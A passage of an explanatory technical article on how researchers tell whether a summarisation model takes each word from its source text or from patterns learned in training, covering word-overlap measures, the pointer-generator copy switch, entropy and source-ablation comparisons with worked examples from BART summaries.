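# How to tell whether a summarisation model draws on its source text or on its training when it produces a word

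## What determines each word of a machine-written summary

A summarisation model is a language model that writes a shorter version of a document, meant to keep its main points. Bao, Li and colleagues, in *FaithBench*, describe summarisation as one of the most common tasks that large language models perform. Many of the words in a summary come from the document, as readers usually assume, but a model can also produce a word because patterns it learned from other texts during training make that word the obvious continuation of the summary so far. The finished sentence looks the same either way, so finding out where a word came from requires examining how the model produced it.

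### One token at a time

Language models read and write text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. A summariser works from two stretches of text: the source, which is the document it has to summarise, and the prefix, which is the part of the summary it has already written. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks one token, adds it to the prefix and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end. If x stands for the source and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the summary, the model computes at step t

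p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

the probability of each possible next token given the source and the prefix. The complete set of these probabilities is the model's full prediction for that step.

The simplest way to pick a token is to take the most probable one. Beam search, a common refinement, keeps several partial summaries at once and favours those with the highest overall probability. Both methods use only the probabilities, and each probability is a single number that combines whatever the source and the prefix contributed.

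Today a user normally gets a summary by prompting a general-purpose model. In *BLooP*, Iyer and Caragea (2026) prompted three open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters with the instruction "Write a paragraph summarizing the given article without preamble", followed by the article. Models of this type are decoder-only. They treat the instruction, the source and the summary so far as one sequence and predict what comes next, and each position can draw only on the positions before it.

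Much of the research on where summary words come from used an older design, the encoder-decoder. Its encoder turns the source into a list of vectors, one per token, each reflecting the words on both sides of that token. Its decoder then writes the summary from left to right. Both parts use attention, which passes information between positions. An encoder-decoder has separate attention modules for links within the source, within the summary, and from the summary back to the source (cross-attention), while a decoder-only model handles all of these links with one module (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, 2025). *BART* and *PEGASUS*, two encoder-decoders from 2019, recur in the experiments on summaries, although decoder-only models have since largely replaced the design for general purposes (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

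The difference affects how an experimenter can remove the source. In an encoder-decoder, the source reaches the summary only through cross-attention, so removing cross-attention removes the source. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *BART* that their decoder without cross-attention is equivalent to an ordinary language model. With a prompted model, the experimenter deletes the article from the prompt and leaves the rest. The difference is also a reason for some caution about applying results from one design to the other. Zhang and Cheng's team found that the two designs scored about equally well after instruction training, but their tests covered question answering, reasoning and translation, and equal scores would not show that the two use a source equally.

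### What training leaves behind

Developers train these models in at least two stages. The first, pre-training, uses very large amounts of general text; Zhang and colleagues trained their models on roughly 1.6 trillion tokens. In this stage, a decoder-only model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. It computes p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which is the summariser's formula without the source. A pre-trained model can therefore continue a text fluently before it has summarised anything.

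Encoder-decoders are trained on tasks that look closer to summarising. For the large version of BART, Lewis and colleagues masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled its sentences, and trained the model to write out the original. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, removed whole sentences from a document and trained the model to write them from what remained. They chose the sentences that shared the most words with the rest of the document, so much of what the model had to write was still in the input. Both tasks teach a model to use its input, but also to supply what the input lacks. If a missing name or date appears nowhere else in the document, the model can only guess it from what texts of that sort usually contain. Lewis and colleagues note that if the corruption destroys all information about the source, BART is simply a language model.

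Fine-tuning is later training on a narrower task. Fine-tuning a summariser on documents paired with human-written reference summaries raises the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference. Zhang and colleagues found that PEGASUS beat the best earlier results on six datasets after fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples from each, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already has. Developers of today's prompted models usually fine-tune them on a wide range of instructions instead.

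The standard fine-tuning objective rewards a model for matching the reference summary. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this objective does not necessarily reward faithfulness to the source. The model can earn the reward by learning phrases that are common in the reference summaries, whether or not they fit the article it is summarising.

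Each stage of training leaves its own word statistics. Some are general. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) mentions "Nations" after "United" and "Obama" after "Barack" as tokens that a summariser produces without relying on the article. Others are specific to one publication. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues blanked out a word in Daily Mail headlines, as in "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". They argued that even a model that only counts short word sequences would correctly fill in "cancer" without reading the article if it had trained on the Daily Mail, because the newspaper so often writes about beating cancer. To test reading, they replaced the names in their articles and questions with arbitrary codes and reshuffled the codes each time,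 so that the answer could only be found in the article.

### Two collections of news summaries

A summariser has to depart further from the wording of its source for some kinds of summary than for others. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, call a summary extractive if it often borrows words and phrases from the source, and abstractive if it describes the content mainly in new language. Many summaries fall between the two.

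Two datasets, one nearer each end of that range, supply most of the examples in this area of research. CNN/DailyMail goes back to Hermann and colleagues, who collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both publishers add bullet points to their stories, and researchers join these into a summary of three or four sentences. XSum is the work of Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*. They gathered 226,711 BBC articles, cut off the introductory sentence that stands above each one, and used that sentence as the summary of the rest. They also measured how much of each dataset's summaries is new, in the sense of not appearing in the article:

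| | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length (words) | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length (words) | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| New words in the summary | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| New two-word sequences | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| New three-word sequences | 72% | 72% | 96% |

Hermann's team described the CNN and Daily Mail bullet points as abstractive, whereas Grusky and colleagues found a strong bias toward extraction in them. Both can be right, because five in six words in the bullet points come from the article, but the writers often rearranged them. The contrast with XSum is clear on ROUGE-2, which measures the overlap in two-word sequences between two texts on a scale from 0 to 100. The opening sentences of an article score 11 against the CNN summaries and 18 against those of the Daily Mail, while an XSum article's opening sentence scores 1.6. A model that mostly copies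 from the article will therefore do reasonably well on CNN/DailyMail but fail on XSum.

Narayan's team built XSum by taking each article's introduction as the summary and removing it from the source text. Journalists need not repeat a fact they have put in the introduction, so the remaining text may not contain it. Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators compare 500 of these human-written summaries with their articles. In 76.9% of the summaries, all three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported. A model fine-tuned on XSum therefore learns from examples that mostly contain something missing from the article.

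### Content that the source does not support

Researchers call content in a summary that the source doesn't support a hallucination, even when it is true. Maynez's team distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information the source doesn't contain. Most later work on summaries uses these terms. Their main example is an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and a mayor, Boris Johnson, but doesn't describe Khan as a former mayor, so the error is intrinsic. Another model wrote of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". "Nigel" is extrinsic because no one by that name appears in the article. The "2016" in the BBC's own summary is also extrinsic because the article doesn't include it, although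 it is the correct year of the election.

The four models that the annotators assessed misrepresented their sources far more often than the journalists did. Between 17% and 20% of the models' summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination, compared with 7.4% of the journalists'. Extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that isn't in the source, appeared in 63% to 72% of the models' summaries, slightly less often than in the journalists' (73.1%). The models added material about as often as their training examples did, but their additions were much less likely to be true.

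Those systems are old, but the problem persists. Bao's team built their benchmark from the hallucinations of ten newer models, and Iyer and Caragea list extraneous information among the common faults of summaries from prompted models.

The word "extrinsic" now has two meanings. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses the older one, content that a reader cannot verify against the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, so a correct date that the model remembered from training would not count as extrinsic. Here the word has the meaning Maynez and colleagues gave it.

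These labels come from comparing two texts, not from observing how the model computed anything, so they cannot show that an addition came from training. In one example from Lewis and colleagues, an addition does seem to have come from training. They ran BART on news articles that appeared after its pre-training text was collected, so the model could not have memorised the events. Its summary of a story about coral reefs off Fiji ended "according to a study in the journal Science". The source did not support the name of the journal, and the most likely explanation is that "Science" is a very common word in that position.

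The "Nigel" in "Nigel Goldsmith" probably comes from both the article and the model's training. The article mentions UKIP in a remark about the voters Goldsmith hoped to win over, and the leader of UKIP at the time was Nigel Farage. The model probably took "UKIP" from the article and then produced the first name that usually follows "UKIP leader". If so, the article helped produce a word that it does not support.

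### The question for a single token

A token is source-supported if a reader could confirm it from the source, however the model arrived at it. A token is source-dependent if its probability changes substantially when someone removes or alters the source. In an example from Xu and Durrett, an article reports a rally during a London mayoral campaign. BART's summary opens "David Cameron has urged Londoners to vote for the Conservatives" and later mentions "Labour's Sadiq Khan". Both surnames are correct. After "David", the model needs the article to predict "Cameron", since a news story could be about any number of Davids. After "Labour's Sadiq", it predicts "Khan" with or without the article. "Khan" is therefore source-supported, because the article refers to "Mr Khan", but not source-dependent.

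The model predicts each token from the source and the prefix, using weights set by training. In that sense every prediction depends completely on training, which is not a third input alongside the other two. An experimenter can, however, observe the prior, which is the set of probabilities for the next token when the source is withheld and only the prefix and any instruction remain. If the prior already favours the token that the model chose, then training and the prefix were enough to produce it.

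Because the model wrote the prefix itself, the source can influence a word indirectly even when it has no direct effect on it. The model writes "Khan" because "Sadiq" comes before it, but the article may well have led the model to write "Sadiq".

A single token can depend on the source, the prefix and the model's training together, so their contributions can't always be divided neatly into shares. For "Cameron", the prefix supplied "David", the source supplied the office in a sentence that refers to "the prime minister" without naming him, and training supplied the connection between them. Xu and Durrett single out "mayoral", in the same summary, as a harder case. The model seems to have put the word together from a diffuse mixture of cues in a passage that mentions a candidate, the capital and City Hall, and did not copy it from any one place in the article.

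## Signs of copying visible in a single run: word overlap, the copy switch and entropy

The checks that need the least computation use a single run of the model. Anyone who has the source and the summary can count the words they share. One older type of summariser has a built-in switch between copying and generating, and an experimenter can record its position at every word. For other models, the entropy of each prediction is a less direct indication of whether the model is copying.

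### Words shared with the source

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and a bigram is a sequence of two. The simplest measure of overlap is the percentage of a summary's n-grams that do not occur in the source. Narayan's team used it to compare CNN/DailyMail with XSum.

Grusky and colleagues designed a pair of measures that separate how much a summary borrows from how long the borrowed passages are. Their procedure goes through the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest sequence, starting there, that also occurs somewhere in the article. If it finds one, even a single word, it marks the sequence as a fragment and continues after it. Otherwise it marks the word as new. With |f| for the length of a fragment and |S| for the length of the summary,

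coverage = (1/|S|) Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to a fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment that each word belongs to, with new words counting as zero. Suppose a ten-word summary contains one fragment of three words and one of four. Its coverage is 0.7 and its density is (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the same seven words formed a single fragment, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would rise to 4.9.

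Grusky's team added density because a writer can rearrange an article's words to express something the article doesn't contain. Long fragments make such a change of meaning less likely but don't rule it out. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) prints the opening of an article about Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency. He planned to fight corruption across the country and to curb violence in the northeast. One of the paper's models gave his name, followed by "says he plans to aggressively fight corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". Fourteen of the sentence's 15 words, all but "says", come from that opening, in fragments of two, six and six words, so coverage is 0.93 and density is 5.1. Yet the model joined two passages and so put the corruption campaign in the wrong place. Density also depends on the raw length of fragments, so it can be high simply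 because a summary repeats a long technical term, an example given in *PeerSum* (2022).

Today's large models copy far less than small summarisers do. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) had nine large language models summarise 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. These summaries had a coverage of 0.83 and a density of 2.7, compared with 0.81 and 2.1 for human-written summaries in the same dataset. The team then trained small models on the large models' summaries. The small models' own summaries had an average coverage of 0.95 and a density of 9.3, so they copied much longer passages than the large models' summaries did.

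On scientific text, the large models stayed somewhat closer to the source than people did. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, gave five open-weight models about 35,600 abstracts, mostly biomedical, for which researchers had written one-sentence summaries. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries were new, meaning they did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46% in the researchers' summaries. For bigrams, the models' range was 74% to 82%, and the researchers' figure was 86%. Most of the models wrote far more than the requested length, which complicates the comparison, but Gemma 3 came close to that length and still only 35% of its words were new.

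A model that rewords everything but keeps the points in their original order is still following the document, although n-grams don't capture this. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On all five datasets, the models kept closer to the order of the source than the human writers did.

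### Where shared words can come from

Word overlap measures the wording that a summary shares with its source. Using it as evidence about the model requires assuming that the model took the shared words from the source, and that assumption can fail in several ways.

Some wording is common to a whole genre. *Project Alexandria* (2025) compared scientific abstracts with versions that language models had rewritten. The longest overlaps were sequences of 11 words, and on inspection most of them were filler phrases common in scientific writing. A model trained on many papers can produce such phrases without having seen the abstract.

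The model may also have seen the document itself in training. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) counts a character of a book as memorised if it falls within a 50-token passage that the model reproduces with a probability above a set threshold. Understanding AI's *Meta’s Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* (2025) reports that the researchers had expected a figure of one or two percent for that book. If that model summarised a chapter, a long fragment in the summary could have come from the prompt or from memory, and its density would be the same either way. Few texts are as widely reproduced as Harry Potter, but the CNN and Daily Mail articles have been online for more than a decade, and a large model may well have seen some of them.

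A model can summarise a book that it hasn't been given. *Attention Flows* (2026) asked models to summarise novels with and without the full text in the prompt. The models' summaries overlapped more with human-written summaries of the same novel when the prompt included the text.

Prompts often contain text besides the source that a model can copy. Lyu and Ke put five sample summaries in their prompts and checked whether three-word sequences from the samples appeared in the output. Depending on the model, 87% to 96% of the generated summaries contained none, but one summary by DeepSeek-R1 consisted entirely of such sequences.

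New wording is equally ambiguous. In another example from See and colleagues, a model wrote that Andy Murray "defeated" Dominic Thiem, where the article's opening describes Thiem "going down" in three sets. An overlap count treats "defeated" as new, but the model had to get the winner from the article. See's team suggest that training supplied the sentence pattern, since many sports summaries in the dataset report that one side beat another by some score. They also warn that mistakes can raise a model's count of new n-grams. A version of their model that couldn't copy produced more new n-grams than the version that could, and many of them were fabrications or miscopied words.

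Overlap is more useful as a rough indicator of whether a text is faithful. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed coverage and density for six models' answers to 839 questions about supplied documents. The models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. With only six models, other differences between them could explain this pattern. The result also concerns whether the source supports the words, not where the model got them.

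### The pointer-generator's switch

See and colleagues built their model, the pointer-generator network, so that it could write words outside its vocabulary of 50,000. The version without copying had to print a placeholder for "Muhammadu Buhari". The full network can choose a word in two ways at each step, and it combines them in one formula:

P(w) = p_gen P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) P_copy(w)

P_vocab is a probability distribution over the fixed vocabulary. P_copy is a distribution over the words in the source, taken directly from the network's attention weights. These weights sum to 1 across the source, and P_copy(w) is the total weight on all the places where w occurs. The switch p_gen, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two distributions.

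The network recalculates the switch at every step:

p_gen = σ(w_h · h + w_s · s + w_x · x + b)

Here h is the attention-weighted average of the source's vectors, s is the decoder's current state, and x is the vector for the previous word. Training sets the values of w_h, w_s, w_x and b, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Words aren't labelled as copied or generated during training, so the network learns whatever use of the switch best predicts the reference summaries.

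Buhari's article contains the word "thwart", which the version without copying replaced with "destabilize". Suppose that P_vocab gives "thwart" 0.05 and "destabilize" 0.30, that the network puts 0.70 of its attention on "thwart", and that "destabilize" doesn't occur in the source. With p_gen at 0.2,

P(thwart) = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.57

P(destabilize) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06

and the network writes "thwart". With p_gen at 0.9, the probabilities become 0.115 and 0.27, and it writes "destabilize".

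The network sets p_gen before it chooses a word, so p_gen is not the probability that the chosen word came from training. If p_gen is 0.2 and a word has a probability of 0.8 in P_vocab and 0.2 in P_copy, each route contributes 0.16. Half of that word's probability therefore came from generation, even though the switch gave copying a weight of 80%.

A more serious problem is that P_vocab also depends on the source. The network computes it from s and h, and h summarises the parts of the article the network is attending to. See's team illustrate this with a model that generates "beat" while attending to "victorious" and "win". A low p_gen is therefore good evidence that the network pointed to a word in the source, but when p_gen is high, the source may still have determined the word even though the network didn't point to it.

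### What the switch does in practice

During training, the average p_gen rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, but it was only 0.17 when the trained network wrote its own summaries. See and colleagues attribute the gap to the network receiving the human-written summary word by word during training, but only its own previous output afterwards. The network copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the people who wrote the reference summaries.

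Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, measured an average p_gen of 0.204 for the released network on CNN/DailyMail, but 0.915 for the tokens that end a sentence. Of all tokens with p_gen above 0.95, 92.1% were sentence-final punctuation. A very high p_gen, the strongest signal for generation, therefore mostly marks full stops. The network uses these to cut copied sentences short, but 52% of the five-word sequences in its summaries that ended in such punctuation also occurred in the article, so in about half of these cases the generating component wrote the same full stop that copying would have produced.

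To see what moves the switch, Wilber's team compared it with the entropy of each component. The entropy of a distribution P is

H = −Σ P(w) log P(w),

which is zero when one word has all the probability and largest when every word is equally likely. On CNN/DailyMail, p_gen had a correlation of −0.47 with the entropy of P_vocab and 0.12 with the entropy of P_copy. For a second network that they trained on XSum, the correlations were −0.55 and 0.54. The network tends to generate when P_vocab strongly favours a few words. On XSum it also tends to generate when its attention is spread over many parts of the source, but on CNN/DailyMail this makes little difference.

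On CNN/DailyMail, a word's part of speech accounted for 59% of the variation in the copy switch, p_gen, while entropy accounted for 27%. Commas, colons and words such as "where" were associated with generation, while proper names and currency signs were associated with copying, which makes sense because a summariser can't paraphrase a name or a price.

On XSum the average p_gen was 0.828. The network copied mainly names and parts of quotations, and its summaries were often unfaithful. One summary said that "firefighters are continuing to search for a man" after a rollercoaster crash, although the article described the rescue as over. Wilber's team suspect that the network had learned a common phrase from other news stories. The p_gen values are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it, since generated words can also come from the article.

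### Forcing the network to generate

Wilber and colleagues also intervened on the switch. They chose a minimum value, p_min, and replaced p_gen at every step with

p_min + (1 − p_min) p_gen.

If p_gen is 0.2 and p_min is 0.5, for example, the new value is 0.6. If p_min is 1, the network can't copy.

One test article reports that the footballer Raheem Sterling, aged 20, was not ready to sign a new contract at Liverpool and had scored six goals that season. With p_min at 0.5 or below, the network still reproduced phrases from the article. At 0.75, it replaced "contract" with "deal" and "managed" with "scored", and one sentence said Sterling had three goals instead of six. At 1, the summary opened with "man utd face manchester city in the premier league on saturday", which has nothing to do with the article. It then described an unnamed 19-year-old with three goals and ended by inviting readers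 to click for more Premier League news.

The network almost certainly learned that last line from its CNN/DailyMail training summaries, because the human-written summary of the same article ends with a similar invitation. The origin of the rest is less clear. The opening sentence has no prefix to continue, yet it is about English football, so the article probably influenced it through h, though football is common enough in the Daily Mail that this could be chance. In either case, the experiment removes the ability to copy but leaves the source in place, so the output at a p_min of 1 isn't the network's prior. The evidence is also limited to a few sample summaries that the researchers read, with no count of errors across the dataset.

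BART, PEGASUS and today's prompted models have no copy switch. Some recent methods add a preference for source wording during generation. Iyer and Caragea's method favours bigrams from the article, and *CoCoLex* (2025), a method for legal text, uses the entropy of the model's prediction to decide how much weight to give that prediction. Neither method shows how the unmodified model selects its words.

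### Entropy in models without a switch

In *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) asked whether entropy could reveal copying in BART and PEGASUS. They measured the entropy of the full prediction at each step in versions of both models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and on XSum.

Their entropy calculation leaves out very unlikely tokens. They rank the tokens by probability, keep the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, rescale those probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the entropy. This makes the two models easier to compare, since PEGASUS has about 96,000 tokens in its vocabulary and BART about 50,000, and a longer tail of unlikely tokens can raise entropy by itself.

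The models Xu's team studied had no copy switch to record, so the team used overlap as a proxy for copying. They called a bigram "existing" if it occurred in the article and "novel" if it didn't. The table gives the median entropies, each followed in brackets by the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Bigrams found in the article | 0.95 (2.6 tokens) | 1.20 (3.3 tokens) |
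| New bigrams | 2.27 (9.7 tokens) | 1.75 (5.8 tokens) |

Both models had fewer plausible options when they wrote a bigram from the article than when they wrote a new one. The difference is large on CNN/DailyMail and much smaller on XSum. These are medians, so any threshold would misclassify many individual tokens. The comparison by Xu's team also has the same weakness as overlap counts, since the model may have written a bigram found in the article anyway.

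Entropy also fell as a sentence went on. On CNN/DailyMail it started high and dropped below 2 after the first fifth, while on XSum it stayed fairly steady until the last fifth. Xu's team read the summaries and concluded that the CNN/DailyMail models make a few uncertain choices at the start of a sentence, which determine the article sentence to use, and then copy it with little uncertainty. High entropy at the start of a sentence therefore doesn't show that the model is ignoring the source, because it may be choosing between several sentences in the article.

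The models' attention fits this account. Xu's team summed the attention from the decoder to the source across all layers and heads, and discarded the 5% of source tokens that received attention at the most steps, since these are often uninformative tokens such as full stops. They then measured how much attention went to places in the article where the previous word of the summary or the word about to be written appeared. When entropy was low, much of the attention went to these two words. This suggests that the model finds the previous word in the article and copies the one that follows it. Xu and colleagues present this as a possible mechanism and caution that focused attention probably does not cause the low entropy. They did not test the effect of blocking that attention, though later work on individual attention heads looked for components that copy.

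### Why low entropy does not identify copying

Some of the low-entropy words in the 2020 study could come from either the source or training. Xu's team mention "York" after "New" as an easy prediction, perhaps because the model copies it from the document, but a model hardly needs a document to make that prediction. They also report that all three words in "16 felony counts" had an entropy below 0.1. The model could hardly have guessed "16" without the article, but "counts" was an obvious continuation of "16 felony".

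Low entropy is also common where there is no document to copy from. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that just over half the tokens in the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before answering had an entropy below 0.01. Many of these were word endings, fragments of code or parts of mathematical expressions, where spelling or syntax leaves little choice. Wuhrmann, Kucharavy and Kucherenko (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, used highly predictable model output to look for training data and studied how it relates to verbatim recall of that data. In a summary, highly predictable text could instead have been copied from the article.

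The medians from 2020 are also a poor guide to current models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) argues that alignment, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences, concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. If so, entropy will be low for much of what a prompted model writes, whether it is copying or not. Entropy can also be hard to measure because some companies show users only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) points out that entropy calculated from these is probably slightly too low.

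Higher entropy does indicate a higher risk of error. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) examined 2,000 answers that a model had based on retrieved documents, and found a correlation of 0.85 between an answer's entropy and the rate of hallucination. Of the answers with entropy above 1.8, 72% contained hallucinations. Of those below 0.6, 94% were factually grounded, and the other 6% were wrong or unsupported even though the model had produced them with little uncertainty. Some methods for making summaries more faithful use a similar link by detecting a rise in entropy where a hallucination begins.

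Entropy cannot separate the influence of the source from that of the prior, because it is calculated from the full prediction, which already combines them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in its summary of the London rally BART gives "Cameron" a probability of 0.97 after "David", and "Khan" the same probability after "Labour's Sadiq". The method used by Xu's team gives both predictions an entropy of exactly zero, because a single token already covers 95% of the probability. Yet without the article, "Cameron" might fall to 0.05 while "Khan" stayed at 0.96.

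## Removing the source and comparing the predictions

An experimenter can test whether BART needed the article to write "Cameron" by removing the article and having the model predict the word again. In this kind of test, called ablation, researchers remove an input or a part of the model and measure how the prediction changes. Xu and Durrett designed an ablation procedure that covers every token of a summary.

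### Three predictions for every token

The fine-tuned model first reads the article and writes its summary in the usual way. The experimenter then goes back through the finished summary and collects three predictions for each token:

- the pre-trained model's prediction without the source (Xu and Durrett used the large version of BART, before any fine-tuning on summaries);
- the fine-tuned model's prediction without the source;
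- the fine-tuned model's prediction with the source, which is the full prediction.

All three predictions start from the same prefix, which the full model wrote. Without the article, a model continuing on its own would soon write about something else, and its predictions could not be compared with the others. The experimenter therefore feeds it the existing summary and records only the probabilities, a method called forced decoding. A transformer can score every token of a known text in one pass, so analysing a summary takes three passes and no retraining.

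The two predictions without the source are versions of the prior, one reflecting only the general text of pre-training and the other also reflecting the reference summaries used in fine-tuning. According to the slides for Xu and Durrett's paper, comparing the fine-tuned model with and without the article tests whether the prediction needs the article, while comparing the pre-trained model with the full model tests whether the prediction even needs fine-tuning.

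To compare two predictions P and Q, Xu and Durrett add up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary:

D(P, Q) = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance D is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 2 when they assign probability to entirely different tokens. Half of D is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one prediction into the other, so at a distance of 0.5 a quarter of the probability would have to move.

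A more common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). Xu and Durrett found it very unstable with such a large vocabulary, because it can become very large when two predictions have little in common. If the full model gives a word a probability of 0.99 and the prior gives it one in a million, that word alone adds 13.7 to the KL divergence. If the prior gives it one in a billion, the word adds 20.5. Yet in both cases the model would almost certainly not have written the word without the article, and D is at least 1.98.

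### A map of a model's predictions

Each token now has two distances from the full prediction, one for the pre-trained model without the source and one for the fine-tuned model without it. Xu and Durrett used these as horizontal and vertical coordinates to map every token in BART's summaries of the development set, which is data held back from training. They then marked out four regions on the map. The shares are for XSum.

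| Region | Distance of the pre-trained model without the source | Distance of the fine-tuned model without the source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the source | 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 69.6% |
| Behaves like a language model | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Matches only the pre-trained model | 0 to 0.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5% |
| Matches only the fine-tuned model | 1.5 to 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 2.1% |

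The remaining 8% or so fall in the gaps, where one distance is below 0.5 and the other is between 0.5 and 1.5. Xu and Durrett drew the boundaries by inspection. They report that the exact positions make little difference because many points lie in the corners or along the sides of the map. The two small regions seem to contain mainly traces of particular texts memorised in pre-training or fine-tuning.

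The largest region, with 69.6% of tokens, contains those whose predictions the article changed substantially. It can include tokens that the model would have written anyway. If both priors give a word a probability of 0.65 and the full model gives it 0.95, both distances are at least 0.6, although the word was already the most probable one without the article. The number of tokens that the model would have got wrong without the article must therefore be smaller than the region's total.

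The two largest regions contain roughly the types of word one would expect. Where BART behaved like a language model, 28.6% of the tokens were prepositions, about twice their share of all tokens (13.9%), and 21.1% were determiners such as "the". Where it needed the source, the most common types were nouns (20.3%), verbs (15.9%) and proper nouns (15.6%). Word type is only a rough guide, though, because nouns also made up 13.5% of the tokens in the language-model region. BART therefore produced a fair number of content words without needing the article.

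### Four words from the London rally

The table gives probabilities that Xu and Durrett published for several words of the summary that begins "David Cameron has urged Londoners to vote for the Conservatives in the mayoral election". It lists each word's probability under the pre-trained model without the source and under the full model, along with the distance and pointwise mutual information (PMI) calculated from them.

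| Word | Without the source | With the source | Distance D | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Khan" | 0.99 | 0.99 | at most 0.02 | 0 |
| "for" | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| "mayoral" | 0.01 | 0.56 | at least 1.10 | 4.0 |
| "Cameron" | 0.01 | 0.99 | at least 1.96 | 4.6 |

The published figures cover only the word that the model chose, so they give only limits for D. For "Cameron", the two probabilities differ by 0.98. The pre-trained model has 0.99 left for all other words and the full model has 0.01, so those words add at least another 0.98, and D is at least 1.96. For "mayoral", the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. For "Khan", both probabilities are 0.99, which leaves each model only 0.01 for other words, so D is at most 0.02. In general, if the chosen word has probability p in one prediction and q in the other, D lies between 2|p − q| and 2 − 2 min(p, q).

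These distances give only the horizontal position on the map. To get the vertical position, Xu and Durrett also ran the fine-tuned model with an empty source. It gave 0.99 to "Khan" and 0.01 to both "mayoral" and "Cameron", the same as the pre-trained model. "Khan" therefore falls in the language-model region, and the other two fall in the region where the prediction depends on the source.

PMI looks only at the chosen word y:

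PMI = log p(y | source, prefix) − log p(y | prefix)

PMI is positive if the source made the word more probable, zero if it made no difference, and negative if it made the word less probable. With natural logarithms, "Cameron" has a PMI of log(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, because the article made it 99 times as probable. The article made "mayoral" 56 times as probable, which gives log(0.56/0.01) = 4.0. The two PMIs are close, although BART, given the article, assigned "Cameron" a probability of 0.99 and "mayoral" only 0.56.

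Because PMI is based on a ratio, it is also very sensitive to the exact value of a small prior. The published prior of 0.01 for "Cameron" could have been rounded from anything between 0.005 and 0.015. Over that range, its PMI falls from 5.3 to 4.2, while the lower limit for D falls only from 1.97 to 1.95. A PMI of 5 is therefore hardly stronger evidence of dependence on the source than a PMI of 4.

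Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, tested how much this sensitivity matters on 5,153 passages from LAMBADA, a dataset in which the last word of a passage is hard to predict without the earlier text. For each passage, they compared the model's prediction from the whole text with its prediction from the last 32 tokens, and selected the words that gained most from the whole text. They selected only wrong words in 20% to 34% of passages, depending on the threshold, when they measured the gain as a log ratio, as PMI does, and in 5% to 14% when they subtracted one probability from the other. They explain that a word rising from 0.0001% to 1% has the same log ratio as a word rising from 0.001% to 10%. The problem is less serious when diagnosing a finished summary, because the experimenter scores only the word that the model wrote, which usually has a fair probability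 under the full model.

Comparing the whole prediction may also help. In *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) ran a similar ablation on translation models, which sometimes need the preceding sentences to choose the right word. They removed those sentences, kept the sentence being translated and the translation so far, and compared the predictions. KL divergence matched human annotations of the context-dependent words at least as well as ratios like PMI did. This is compatible with Xu and Durrett's preference for D, because Sarti's team only had to pick out the words that scored well above average within each example, whereas a map needs a scale that means the same for every token.

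### An empty input is unlike the training data

Every summary in BART's fine-tuning data came with an article. Its prediction from an empty input might therefore result from the unusual input rather than from what the model learned about language in training.

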